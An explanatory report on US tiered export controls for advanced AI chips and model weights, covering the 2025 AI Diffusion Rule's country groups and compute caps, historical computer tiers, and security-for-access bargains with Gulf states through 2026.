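# Tiered access to advanced AI technology: how states exchange security commitments for chips and models

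## What tiered access is and why it involves a trade-off

A tiered access regime is a set of rules that gives different groups of countries, companies or people different access to the same technology. Some get it freely, some get a limited amount or have to meet conditions first, and some get nothing. Governments were sorting the foreign buyers of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, long before the present concern with artificial intelligence. In the United States, this is mostly done by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces most export controls on AI technology. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a chapter of the US export rules, still refers to a group of destinations for powerful computers as "Computer Tier 3".

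The United States has tried several versions of tiered access to AI since January 2025. It is the main example because it has the most to give or withhold. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) described American firms as by far the dominant exporters of AI hardware.

### What governments control

Advanced AI chips are processors for training or running large AI models that are powerful enough to fall under US export controls. They are the easiest thing to control because they are physical objects, they are expensive, and serious work takes a great many of them. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the price of 50,000 H100 chips from the American company Nvidia at roughly $1.25 billion. It estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips of an older, weaker kind.

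Model weights are harder to guard. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, explains that a developer first designs a model's structure and writes it as computer code, which produces nothing useful until it is trained. Training feeds the program large quantities of data and adjusts millions or billions of numbers, the weights, until its outputs improve. The structure is often public, or easier to work out than a new set of weights is to train, so the weights hold most of the value. A thief who copies them gets the finished model without paying for the chips to train it. The rule created the first American control on weights, but BIS never enforced it and removed it from the regulations in November 2026.

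Export controls are harder to apply when chips and models are used over a network. A company in Shanghai that rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia never takes possession of a chip, and a person who types questions into a chatbot never receives the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that industry relied on those opinions for years, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access.

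The government still acted twice in 2026. In June, the Commerce Department suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, treating a connection to a model as an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an expansion from transfers of technology to "mere usage". In November, BIS took a less direct approach to chips by making the licence to ship them depend on whether the data centre will rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

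### Licences, re-exports and diversion

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item or technology abroad, or to release it to a foreign person, even within the country. Under American rules, an engineer in California who shows controlled source code to a foreign colleague in the same office has made a "deemed export" to the colleague's country of citizenship or permanent residence.

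Suppose Nvidia designs a chip in California, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and it then goes to a data centre in Malaysia. That last trip is a re-export, which BIS's *What is a reexport?* defines as the movement of an item under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another. If the data centre sells the chip to another firm in Malaysia, or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer and may require a new licence. American rules can therefore apply to a data centre that takes on Chinese customers long after its chips arrived. Passing the chip on to a buyer or country without approval is diversion, which most of the tiered access system exists to prevent.

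The chip in this example may never have been in the United States, but US rules can still cover it in one of two ways. The first applies to foreign goods that contain enough controlled American content, usually more than 25% of the product's value, or 10% for a few destinations. The second, which is more important for AI chips, is the foreign direct product rule. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* extend US jurisdiction to goods made abroad directly from specified American technology or software. They also cover goods from a plant that is itself a product of that technology, or has a major component that is. Advanced chip factories depend on American equipment and design software, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip, whatever its destination. BIS kept this worldwide scope when it repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues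 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

An item can fall under the American rules and still not need a licence. Whether it needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. If a licence is necessary, the outcome depends heavily on how officials review the application. They may start from a presumption of denial, which in practice means refusal, or judge each case on its merits. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review. This was a large change in policy, though those exports still need a licence. A government can create tiers with these rules alone, with no licence for close allies, a standing exemption or a sympathetic review for the middle tier, and presumed denial for adversaries.

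### The trade-off

Wide access brings the supplier money and influence. The Carnegie Endowment describes an American hope that chip sales would draw back countries drifting towards Chinese technology. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS accepted that the world would not get the full benefit of advanced AI unless foreign companies could obtain chips in large quantities, and that American developers might need to build big clusters abroad to keep their lead. But it also acknowledged that every export adds some risk of theft or diversion, even one to an approved company in an allied country with strong controls of its own.

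The trade-off is harder to manage because the sellers are not the ones worrying about leaks. CSIS observes that data-centre companies go where power is cheap and governments offer incentives. Washington does not always trust those places, and each new site adds a route by which chips could reach China.

If a supplier could only sell or refuse, both options would be bad when it doubted the buyer. Conditions partly solve this problem by letting the supplier sell in exchange for inspections, security measures or a break with a rival. Their usefulness depends on whether anyone can check that the buyer keeps its word.

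The recipient gains computing power or models that it could not soon produce itself, and gives up some freedom of action in return. The Emirati technology company G42 is the standard example from before the Diffusion Rule. To get Nvidia chips, it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. This followed months of negotiation that, according to the Carnegie Endowment, frustrated most of those involved.

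Dependence is a less visible drawback. A country that builds its AI industry on American chips has to trust that future American governments will keep supplying them. CSIS predicted in early 2025 that ambitious countries in the middle tier would resent this and slowly drift away rather than openly revolt, perhaps with a group of countries building a more modest set of technologies of their own. Their exposure to American decisions is real. In June 2026, customers around the world lost access to two Anthropic models on the day of an American order in which their governments had no say.

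A supplier also loses more and gains less from strict conditions when a rival can "backfill", meaning sell to customers the supplier has refused or restricted. American officials judged in January 2025 that China had no large surplus of AI chips to export, which is why they thought they could set such strict conditions.

### Four things a government can trust

Tiered access requires deciding who or what to trust. American rules have granted trusted status to countries, companies, data centres and individual people, and each choice leaves a different gap.

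Countries are the simplest unit for assigning access, because every shipment has a destination. The Diffusion Rule would have given eighteen allies almost unrestricted access to chips while capping imports for most of the world. But a trusted country can contain untrusted buyers. BIS pointed to reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no restriction applied.

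The headquarters test addresses that problem by treating a company according to where it or its ultimate parent is based, wherever it operates. Since November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Europe, for example, has needed a licence for advanced chips just as its parent does. Enough exporters were unsure whether this still applied that BIS had to confirm it in May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Because the test depends on the location of a head office, it may not capture more complicated ownership. In September 2025, BIS tried to address part of this problem by extending its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign firm at least half owned by such companies. It suspended the change six weeks later, until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

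A single data centre is a narrower unit, and inspectors can visit it. In October 2024 BIS extended its "validated end user" programme, which approves recipients in advance, to data centres abroad. Once a data centre meets strict security requirements, American exporters can ship to it under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country must also assure the US government that the technology will be safe there.

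Trust based on nationality is the hardest kind to apply online. The June 2026 order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two Anthropic models. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone, including Americans.

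Real regimes mix these units. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-headquartered companies operating in those countries if exporters report the shipments.

### Rules, bilateral agreements and declarations

A single state imposes many of these arrangements, although people often call them all agreements. The Diffusion Rule, for example, was an American regulation that sorted the whole world into groups, and no other government signed it. The state can also drop such a measure without consulting anyone. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, four months after publishing it. Some unilateral measures are private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the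 "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular activity, without publishing the order. Officials sometimes make a request instead of issuing an order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

In a bilateral agreement, two governments each make commitments. One example is the AI Acceleration Partnership between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, described in the Emirati newspaper The National (2026). These agreements supplement unilateral rules rather than replace them. The Emirates have needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023, so the chips arrive only when the US government approves them, even with an agreement in place.

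A multilateral declaration is weaker still. The prominent example is Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its declaration with the United States in December 2025 (Hudson Institute, 2026). The day before, the United States and Japan had signed a separate bilateral document that welcomes the initiative (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). By August 2026, ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories to the declaration and 35 to a separate statement about AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises that statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

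Signing the declaration does not entitle a state to chips. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding statement of intent that brings no new semiconductor policies, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) found no licensing requirements attached to it as of March. Singapore was a founding signatory, but eleven months later the November rule listed it as one of five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

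The regimes that have actually decided who gets chips and models since 2025 are nearly all unilateral rules or bilateral deals.

### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| May 2025 | The United States and the United Arab Emirates announce their AI Acceleration Partnership. |
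| 30 September 2025 | BIS publishes its rule on firms that blacklisted companies own by half or more. |
| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends the ownership rule until 9 November 2026. |
| 11 December 2025 | The United States and Japan sign a bilateral document that welcomes Pax Silica. |
| 12 December 2025 | Seven countries sign the Pax Silica declaration. |
| January 2026 | Qatar and the United Arab Emirates join Pax Silica. |
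| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves some chip exports to China and Macau to case-by-case review. |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that the headquarters test still applies to advanced chips. |
| 2 June 2026 | The White House releases an executive order on advanced AI innovation and security. |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to both models, and Anthropic disables them for all users. |
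| 26 June 2026 | The Commerce Department allows certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. |
| 26 June 2026 | The State Department names ten new Pax Silica signatories and the signers of the AI statement. |
| 30 June 2026 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models. |
| 1 July 2026 | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide. |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files its rule on remote access to chips for public inspection. |
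| 19 November 2026 | The remote-access rule takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. |

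## How the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries and set limits

Until January 2025, American controls on advanced chips applied to China and a few dozen other countries. The October 2022 controls required licences for shipments to China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added other countries it considered risky, along with companies whose parent was based in an arms-embargoed country. A data centre in Warsaw or Zurich could still buy any number of chips.

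Unlike earlier controls, the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for every export of an advanced chip, whatever the destination, with exemptions for buyers that BIS trusted. BIS had based the earlier controls on the view that even a few chips could help a hostile military. The new rule focused on quantity because BIS wanted the clusters that could train the most advanced models to be in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse. It left small purchases nearly unrestricted and became stricter as a buyer's total grew.

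### Three groups of countries

Commentators usually describe the rule as having three tiers. The regulation itself sorts countries into a list of favoured destinations, the existing arms-embargoed group, and everyone else.

The favoured list had eighteen partners besides the United States. Four were English-speaking allies (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and three were in East Asia (Japan, South Korea and Taiwan). The rest were Norway and ten EU members: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. A company based in one of these places could import any number of chips there without a licence if it signed a one-time certificate. In it, the company promised not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent such companies enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold.

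BIS kept its existing policy for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5, under which it reviews license applications with a presumption of denial. CSIS lists China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Myanmar, Syria and Venezuela among the Group D:5 countries.

The middle group included most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen. BIS also applied the headquarters test to this group, so an Indian company with a data centre in Germany could not use the German exemption. A German company could apply for permission to build in India.

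### The criteria for the favoured list

BIS gave two criteria for including a country on the list of eighteen. The government had to have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. The part of the rule on model weights lists the same eighteen countries, but its second criterion is about economic benefits. BIS did not publish scores, country-by-country reasons or a procedure for joining the list.

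The actual list is hard to derive from these criteria. It included only ten of the 27 EU members, leaving out Poland, Austria, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states, among others. Yet EU law on exporting dual-use goods applies in all 27, so on paper Poland has the same controls as Germany, which was on the list. Membership of international bodies doesn't explain the list either. Taiwan was on it but does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral group for controlling dual-use exports, while Poland and Switzerland belong but were left off.

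CSIS infers that Washington applied an unofficial second filter because it wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement closely matched its own, and saw some of its East European allies as diversion risks. This explanation is plausible for Poland and the Baltic states, which border Russia or Belarus, but less so for Austria or Luxembourg, and BIS offered no evidence for it.

CSIS cites neutrality to explain Switzerland's omission, but that can't be the whole reason, because Ireland is also militarily neutral and made the list. Israel's omission is the hardest to explain by the second criterion. Israel has a large AI and chip-design industry and close security ties to the United States, and it would be hard to argue that New Zealand's AI ecosystem serves the common interest better. Israel's omission must therefore be due to the first criterion or to a reason BIS did not state.

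CSIS described the countries on the list as intelligence partners, close West European allies, and places indispensable to the chip industry, and that description fits the list better than the official criteria do. A government outside those groups had no published test it could work towards passing.

### How the rule measured computing power

The limits are in total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines for a single chip as:

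TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add calculations the chip can do per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a model. The formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry counts each calculation as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. The bit length is how many bits each number takes up. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length makes speeds at different lengths roughly comparable.

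If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS counts the highest result. It uses the chip's ordinary speed, even if the manufacturer advertises a faster one for data with many zeros.

The worldwide licence requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, equivalent to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. BIS also covered less powerful chips, from a TPP of 1,600, if their performance per square millimetre was high enough. It largely exempted chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips.

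Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,832, more than three times the threshold. TPP adds up across chips, so BIS could use the same unit to limit a shipment, a company or a country.

### How a buyer in the middle group could get chips

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100 chips | Does it use up the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
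| Small order | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million per country for 2025–2027 | 49,900 | Yes |
| Ordinary licence after a government assurance | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 99,800 | Yes |
| National validated end user | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Universal validated end user (only for companies based in the United States or a favoured country) | A share of the company's total computing power | Depends on the company | No |

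**Small orders.** A university or a medium-sized company could buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The buyer certified that it was within the limit, and the exporter sent the certificate to BIS. For shipments above about 200 H100s, the exporter had to notify BIS in advance. The annual limit applied to the buyer's ultimate parent, so a company could not buy more by ordering through subsidiaries. Sales through distributors did not qualify.

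The country cap counted only licensed chips, and BIS set no limit on how many buyers in a country could use the small-order exemption. Thirty unrelated companies could therefore have imported more H100s in one year than the whole country could get under licence in three. This helped ordinary commerce, but it also gave smugglers an obvious route, since a front company could sign a certificate as easily as a legitimate buyer.

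Anyone who wanted more chips than the rule allowed without a licence had to apply for one. Officials would presume approval until the country reached its cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), and after that they would refuse. The cap was the same for India as for Malta and covered 2025 to 2027. A country that used up its allocation in the first year would have to wait for the Bureau of Industry and Security to set a new one. Chips that broke, left the country or went to another owner stopped counting towards the cap.

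Each application needed a real purchase order, and a licence lasted one year instead of the usual four, so companies could not easily reserve a share of the allocation for later. BIS promised to publish running totals. The importing government had no formal role in deciding which of its companies got the chips.

BIS could raise a country's cap by up to 100% if its government assured the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. A company that wanted this increase for its country could name officials in its government for the United States to contact. The rule's list of countries that had given such assurances was empty when the rule was published.

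**National validated end users.** This status was for a single company in a single country. A company from anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group could apply, and several could hold the status in the same country. Each had its own allowance, which rose every quarter until the end of 2026:

| Date | TPP per company per country | In H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
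| Last quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Last quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

BIS based these figures on an estimate of the clusters that the most advanced models would need, and set the allowance about twelve months, or one generation, behind that estimate. An approved company could become very large but was not supposed to reach the frontier.

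Applicants for approval had to give BIS a list of the data centre's current and potential customers, and BIS could add requirements that depended on the country. The rule is inconsistent about the role of the applicant's government. Under one passage, the United States "may" first seek assurances from that government, but under another, eligibility depends on an arrangement between the two governments.

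A company based in the United States or a favoured country could apply to become a universal validated end user, which would let it build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group under one authorisation. BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days and said it would add no requirements beyond the published ones. It made neither commitment to applicants for national validated end user status. According to CSIS, the big cloud companies already had most of the necessary security systems, which gave them a further advantage over local firms.

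The universal route limited where a company could place its computing power:

- No more than 25% could be outside the United States and the favoured countries.
- No more than 7% could be in any one country outside that group.
- An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, with at most 70,000 (7%) in any one of them, such as Malaysia. Those 70,000 would exceed Malaysia's country cap, and a second American company could place up to 7% of its own chips there too.

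The cap of 49,900 mainly limited how much computing power a middle-group country's own companies could own without American approval of each company, not how much the country could host. CSIS found that the industry overall already met the location limits, with over half of AI data-centre capacity in the United States and over three-quarters in the favoured group. The limits would have restricted future expansion more than existing business.

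### Why a fixed cap buys fewer chips over time

The number of chips in a country's allocation is 790 million divided by the TPP of one chip. For the H100, that is 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 49,900.

Nvidia's next generation included the B200, which does about 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Its TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000, so the same allocation covers about 21,900 B200s. The later GB300 does about 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, for a TPP of 60,000.

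| Chip | TPP per chip | Country cap in chips | Small-order limit in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 49,900 | 1,699 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,900 | 747 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 13,200 | 448 |

CSIS used conversions from the research firm SemiAnalysis and got nearly the same results. It also projected the trend to 2027, assuming chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, and got about 6,400 chips of the kind it expected that year.

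A country can have fewer chips and the same total computing power if each chip does more. For example, 21,900 B200s can do as many 8-bit operations per second as 49,900 H100s. CSIS is therefore only partly right to call this a shrinking cap. The country does fall behind everyone else, because developers outside the middle group can keep adding newer chips without limit.

A country that used its whole allocation on GB300s would also have got about a third less 8-bit computing power than one that bought H100s. The GB300's high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful for running models that are already trained. At 8 bits it does only about 5,000 trillion operations per second. Because only a chip's highest TPP counted, the limits would have penalised buyers who wanted the newest hardware for training.

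### The control on closed model weights

BIS put a separate control on the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to CSIS, this was about ten times the computation used to train GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

The rule shows how to estimate the total number of operations used to train a model. For each item of training data, a simple network performs about two operations per weight to produce an output and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of data items. A model with one trillion weights would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 16.7 trillion items.

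Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and officials would by default deny one for any company based outside the favoured group. Companies from the favoured group were exempt and could store the weights in a middle-group country if the facility met strict security standards. The control also covered models that foreign developers trained abroad on chips under American jurisdiction.

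BIS let customers abroad keep using the models over a network, and it let companies based in the United States or a favoured country have their permanent foreign employees work with the weights. The government restricted both in June 2026.

Several details were there to prevent evasion or keep the threshold sensible:

- If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations behind that data too. Otherwise it could have used a large model to teach a smaller one and stayed under the limit.
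- Published weights were exempt. So were models that someone had adapted from published ones with limited extra training, up to 25% of the original operations or 2.5 × 10^25, whichever was higher.
- A closed model was exempt if it took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model, because a thief could download the open one instead.

The last exemption would raise the threshold as open models improved, without any action by BIS. The country cap had no such mechanism. The exemption for published weights also gave developers in the middle group a reason to publish. CSIS warned that this could strengthen the open-model movement, to which Chinese developers contributed the most.

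The number of operations used to train a model is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is, because developers learn to get more from the same computing power. A later model trained with fewer operations than a fixed threshold can therefore match an earlier one that exceeded it. BIS called training operations a "reasonable proxy" and said it would consider better measures.

The country cap on chips was large enough to train a model that the rule would control. A single cluster of 49,900 H100s, running at 40% of its top speed at 16 bits, would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about two months, although several buyers would probably have shared the allocation. BIS prohibited approved companies from training such models outside the favoured group without permission, rather than relying on chip quantities to limit them.

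### The computer tiers of the 1990s

In 1996, decades before the AI Diffusion Rule, the Clinton administration began sorting countries into four tiers for US exports of high-performance computers. Western Europe, Japan and other close allies were in the first tier and could buy freely. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel were in the third, where the limit depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military. States such as Iran and North Korea were in the fourth and could buy almost nothing.

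The unit was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and it applied to a single computer. A civilian buyer in the third tier could at first get a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Ordinary business computers were soon approaching that speed, and the government had to keep raising the limit:

| Announcement | Licence-free limit for civilian buyers in the third tier |
|---|---|
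| In force from January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

That is a 27-fold increase in six years. In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the study behind the original limits lacked good evidence for its main conclusions. In December 2000 the office judged the whole system ineffective, mainly because a country could exceed the limit for a single machine by linking many uncontrolled computers. It also considered MTOPS an outdated measure.

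In the Diffusion Rule, BIS dealt with the linking problem by adding up TPP across all the chips in a company or country, so a buyer gained nothing by splitting its computing power among smaller units. The exception was for small orders, and even there the limit applied to a buyer's yearly total.

The rule only partly solved the problem of limits becoming outdated. Its published schedule raised the allowance for national validated end users eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, but the country cap stayed flat for three years, and BIS left everything after 2027 to annual reviews. The 4,800 threshold for a single chip was fixed, much like the MTOPS limits. If the rule had survived, officials would probably have had to choose, as in the 1990s, between raising the limits repeatedly and restricting hardware that had become ordinary.

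The third of the old tiers remains in BIS's regulations as "Computer Tier 3." Some computers sent to countries in that tier still need extra checks after delivery.

### What happened to the rule

Exporters were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025, though some security requirements would not apply until January 2026. But in May 2025, after industry and foreign governments protested, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, so the caps never restricted a sale.

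The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster notes that this left companies unsure whether the parts that had merely confirmed older guidance were still valid. On 19 November 2026, BIS removed most of the rule, including a number of its licence exceptions and the control on model weights, in the same document that introduced the new controls on remote access. The press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers only remote access, not the repeal.

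Two parts of the rule survived. One is a manufacturing exemption that lets private companies outside the group of arms-embargoed countries receive chips without a licence in order to develop, produce or store such hardware. The companies may not use the chips to train models, and the products must go to permitted customers. Without the exemption, an assembly plant could need a licence to receive the chips it puts into servers.

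The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It lets BIS attach conditions to a chip even in a country that needs no licence to buy it, which is how the November 2026 controls on data centres work.

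## What countries promise in return for access

Most of the bargaining over chips has been with the Gulf states, partly because their companies already needed a licence for advanced chips. The Diffusion Rule would have extended that requirement to most of the world, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It kept enforcing the older requirement for countries it considered risky, as it confirmed in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The Gulf states also had cheap energy, a great deal of money to invest and plans for some of the world's largest data centres.

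American officials have asked for five kinds of promise: export controls that match their own, secure data centres, inspection, a break with Chinese suppliers, and investment in the United States. These promises differ widely in who pays for them and whether anyone can tell if the recipient keeps them.

### Who pays for each promise and who can check it

A government that promises to match American export controls has to pay for licensing staff, customs checks and prosecutions. Its traders also lose some re-export business, which matters in a shipping hub like Dubai. Outsiders can read the resulting laws but find it much harder to tell how strictly officials apply them. BIS keeps an export control officer in the Emirates who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods, and it cited this work when it relaxed its rules for the country in July 2026.

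Operators pay most of the cost of data-centre security. The November 2026 agreement between the United States and Qatar covers physical access, remote access and "know your customer" checks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The customer checks may cost the most over time, because the operator has to turn away paying customers. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes what such checks can involve: whether the customer was in business before October 2022, where its money comes from, and whether its ultimate owner has links to an arms-embargoed country. The first American chip controls on China began in October 2022, so checking that date helps to catch shell companies set up to evade them. But the operator keeps all these records, so BIS has to rely on the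 operator's honesty unless someone can inspect them.

When a host government allows inspections, it gives up some control over its own territory, and the operator and its customers give up some confidentiality. According to the Fudan analysis, if American officials could examine servers and read operating logs, a data centre would become a kind of American "enclave" on foreign soil. Inspectors can count the servers in a building, but they need the logs to find out how the servers have been used. Two bills in Congress, both called the Chip Security Act, would require controlled chips to include a way of verifying their location. That would help to show that a chip had left the building, but not who had been renting it. Hancock (2026) reported in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* that in November 2026 lawmakers were still trying to attach the measure to the annual defence bill.

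A company that breaks with Chinese suppliers has to replace equipment and sell investments, as G42 did. It also loses some bargaining power, because it can no longer easily threaten to go back to Huawei. Inspectors can recognise a Huawei server on sight, but ownership is harder to check because an investor can move a stake in a Chinese company to a related fund.

Some countries seeking access promise to invest in the United States, but this investment does nothing to prevent leaks. Their state funds and companies provide the money. Both governments can count it, but they can't easily tell whether the investors would have spent it there anyway. Fudan University puts the Emirates' pledge at about $1.4 trillion over ten years for American energy and AI projects. That is about $140 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of the country's annual output. Either the figure includes a lot of investment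 that was already likely, or the Emirates will probably fall short of it.

### An illustrative example of the bargain

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative, and the units are arbitrary.

Suppose a sale is worth 1.4 units to the supplier, with 1 unit from revenue and influence and 0.4 from denying a rival the customer. If a leak to an adversary does 20 units of harm to the supplier, its expected loss is 20 times the leak rate.

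| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's gain | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Leak rate | 10% | 3% |
| Expected loss | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Net result for the supplier | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Decision | Refuse | Sell |

The supplier breaks even at a leak rate of 7% (1.4 ÷ 20), so it doesn't need perfect safeguards, but it must know roughly how well they work. If it believes the rate is 3% and the true figure is 8%, it makes a sale it should have refused.

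The recipient values access at 1.5 and pays 0.3 for the safeguards. It could get something worth 0.9 from a rival supplier without these conditions. Let *p* be the chance that the first supplier later cuts it off, leaving it with nothing. The recipient accepts only if:

(1 − *p*) × 1.5 − 0.3 > 0.9

This is true only when *p* is below 20%. The limit would be higher if the recipient could still turn to the rival after a cut-off. For example, if a late switch were worth 0.5, the recipient would tolerate a risk of up to 30%.

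A supplier known for cutting off access can't ask for as much in return. With no risk of a cut-off, a supplier's offer is worth 1.2 to the recipient after safeguards, 0.3 more than the rival's, so the supplier could demand further concessions worth nearly 0.3. At a 10% risk the margin falls to 0.15, and at 20% it disappears.

The risk of a cut-off that the recipient will accept depends just as much on what the rival can offer. If the rival had nothing to offer, which is roughly what American officials believed of China in January 2025, the recipient would accept a risk of up to 80%. If the rival's offer were worth 1.2, the recipient would accept no risk.

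The example also shows why it is odd to grant a security exemption in return for investment. Suppose the recipient refuses to pay for safeguards but offers an investment worth 0.7 to the supplier. The supplier's result rises from −0.6 to +0.1, so it agrees to sell, but the leak rate is still 10%. The recipient might prefer this deal, because it expects a return on the investment and may find it cheaper than the safeguards. The supplier would do better to insist on the safeguards, but officials who care more about the investment than about leaks may not insist.

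### The Gulf agreements

In May 2025, during President Trump's tour of the Gulf, the Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its centrepiece is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with several American companies. A preliminary agreement that year would let the Emirates import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

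The first large approvals came six months later, in November 2025, and were much smaller. The Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Humain's approval covered less than 6% of the 600,000 Nvidia chips it had said earlier that day it planned to buy. The companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, but BIS was still discussing these with them when the department announced the approvals in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

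For comparison, the Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country was 790 million TPP over three years. The figures for Qatar assume it buys GB300s, because the Commerce Department promised only "advanced chips".

| Recipient | Approval | Maximum chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the old country cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (Emirates) | November 2025 | 35,000 | 2.1 billion | 2.7 |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | November 2025 | 35,000 | 2.1 billion | 2.7 |
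| QAI (Qatar) | November 2026, through 2028 | 100,000 | 6 billion | 7.6 |
| American companies in Qatar | November 2026, through 2028 | 200,000 | 12 billion | 15.2 |

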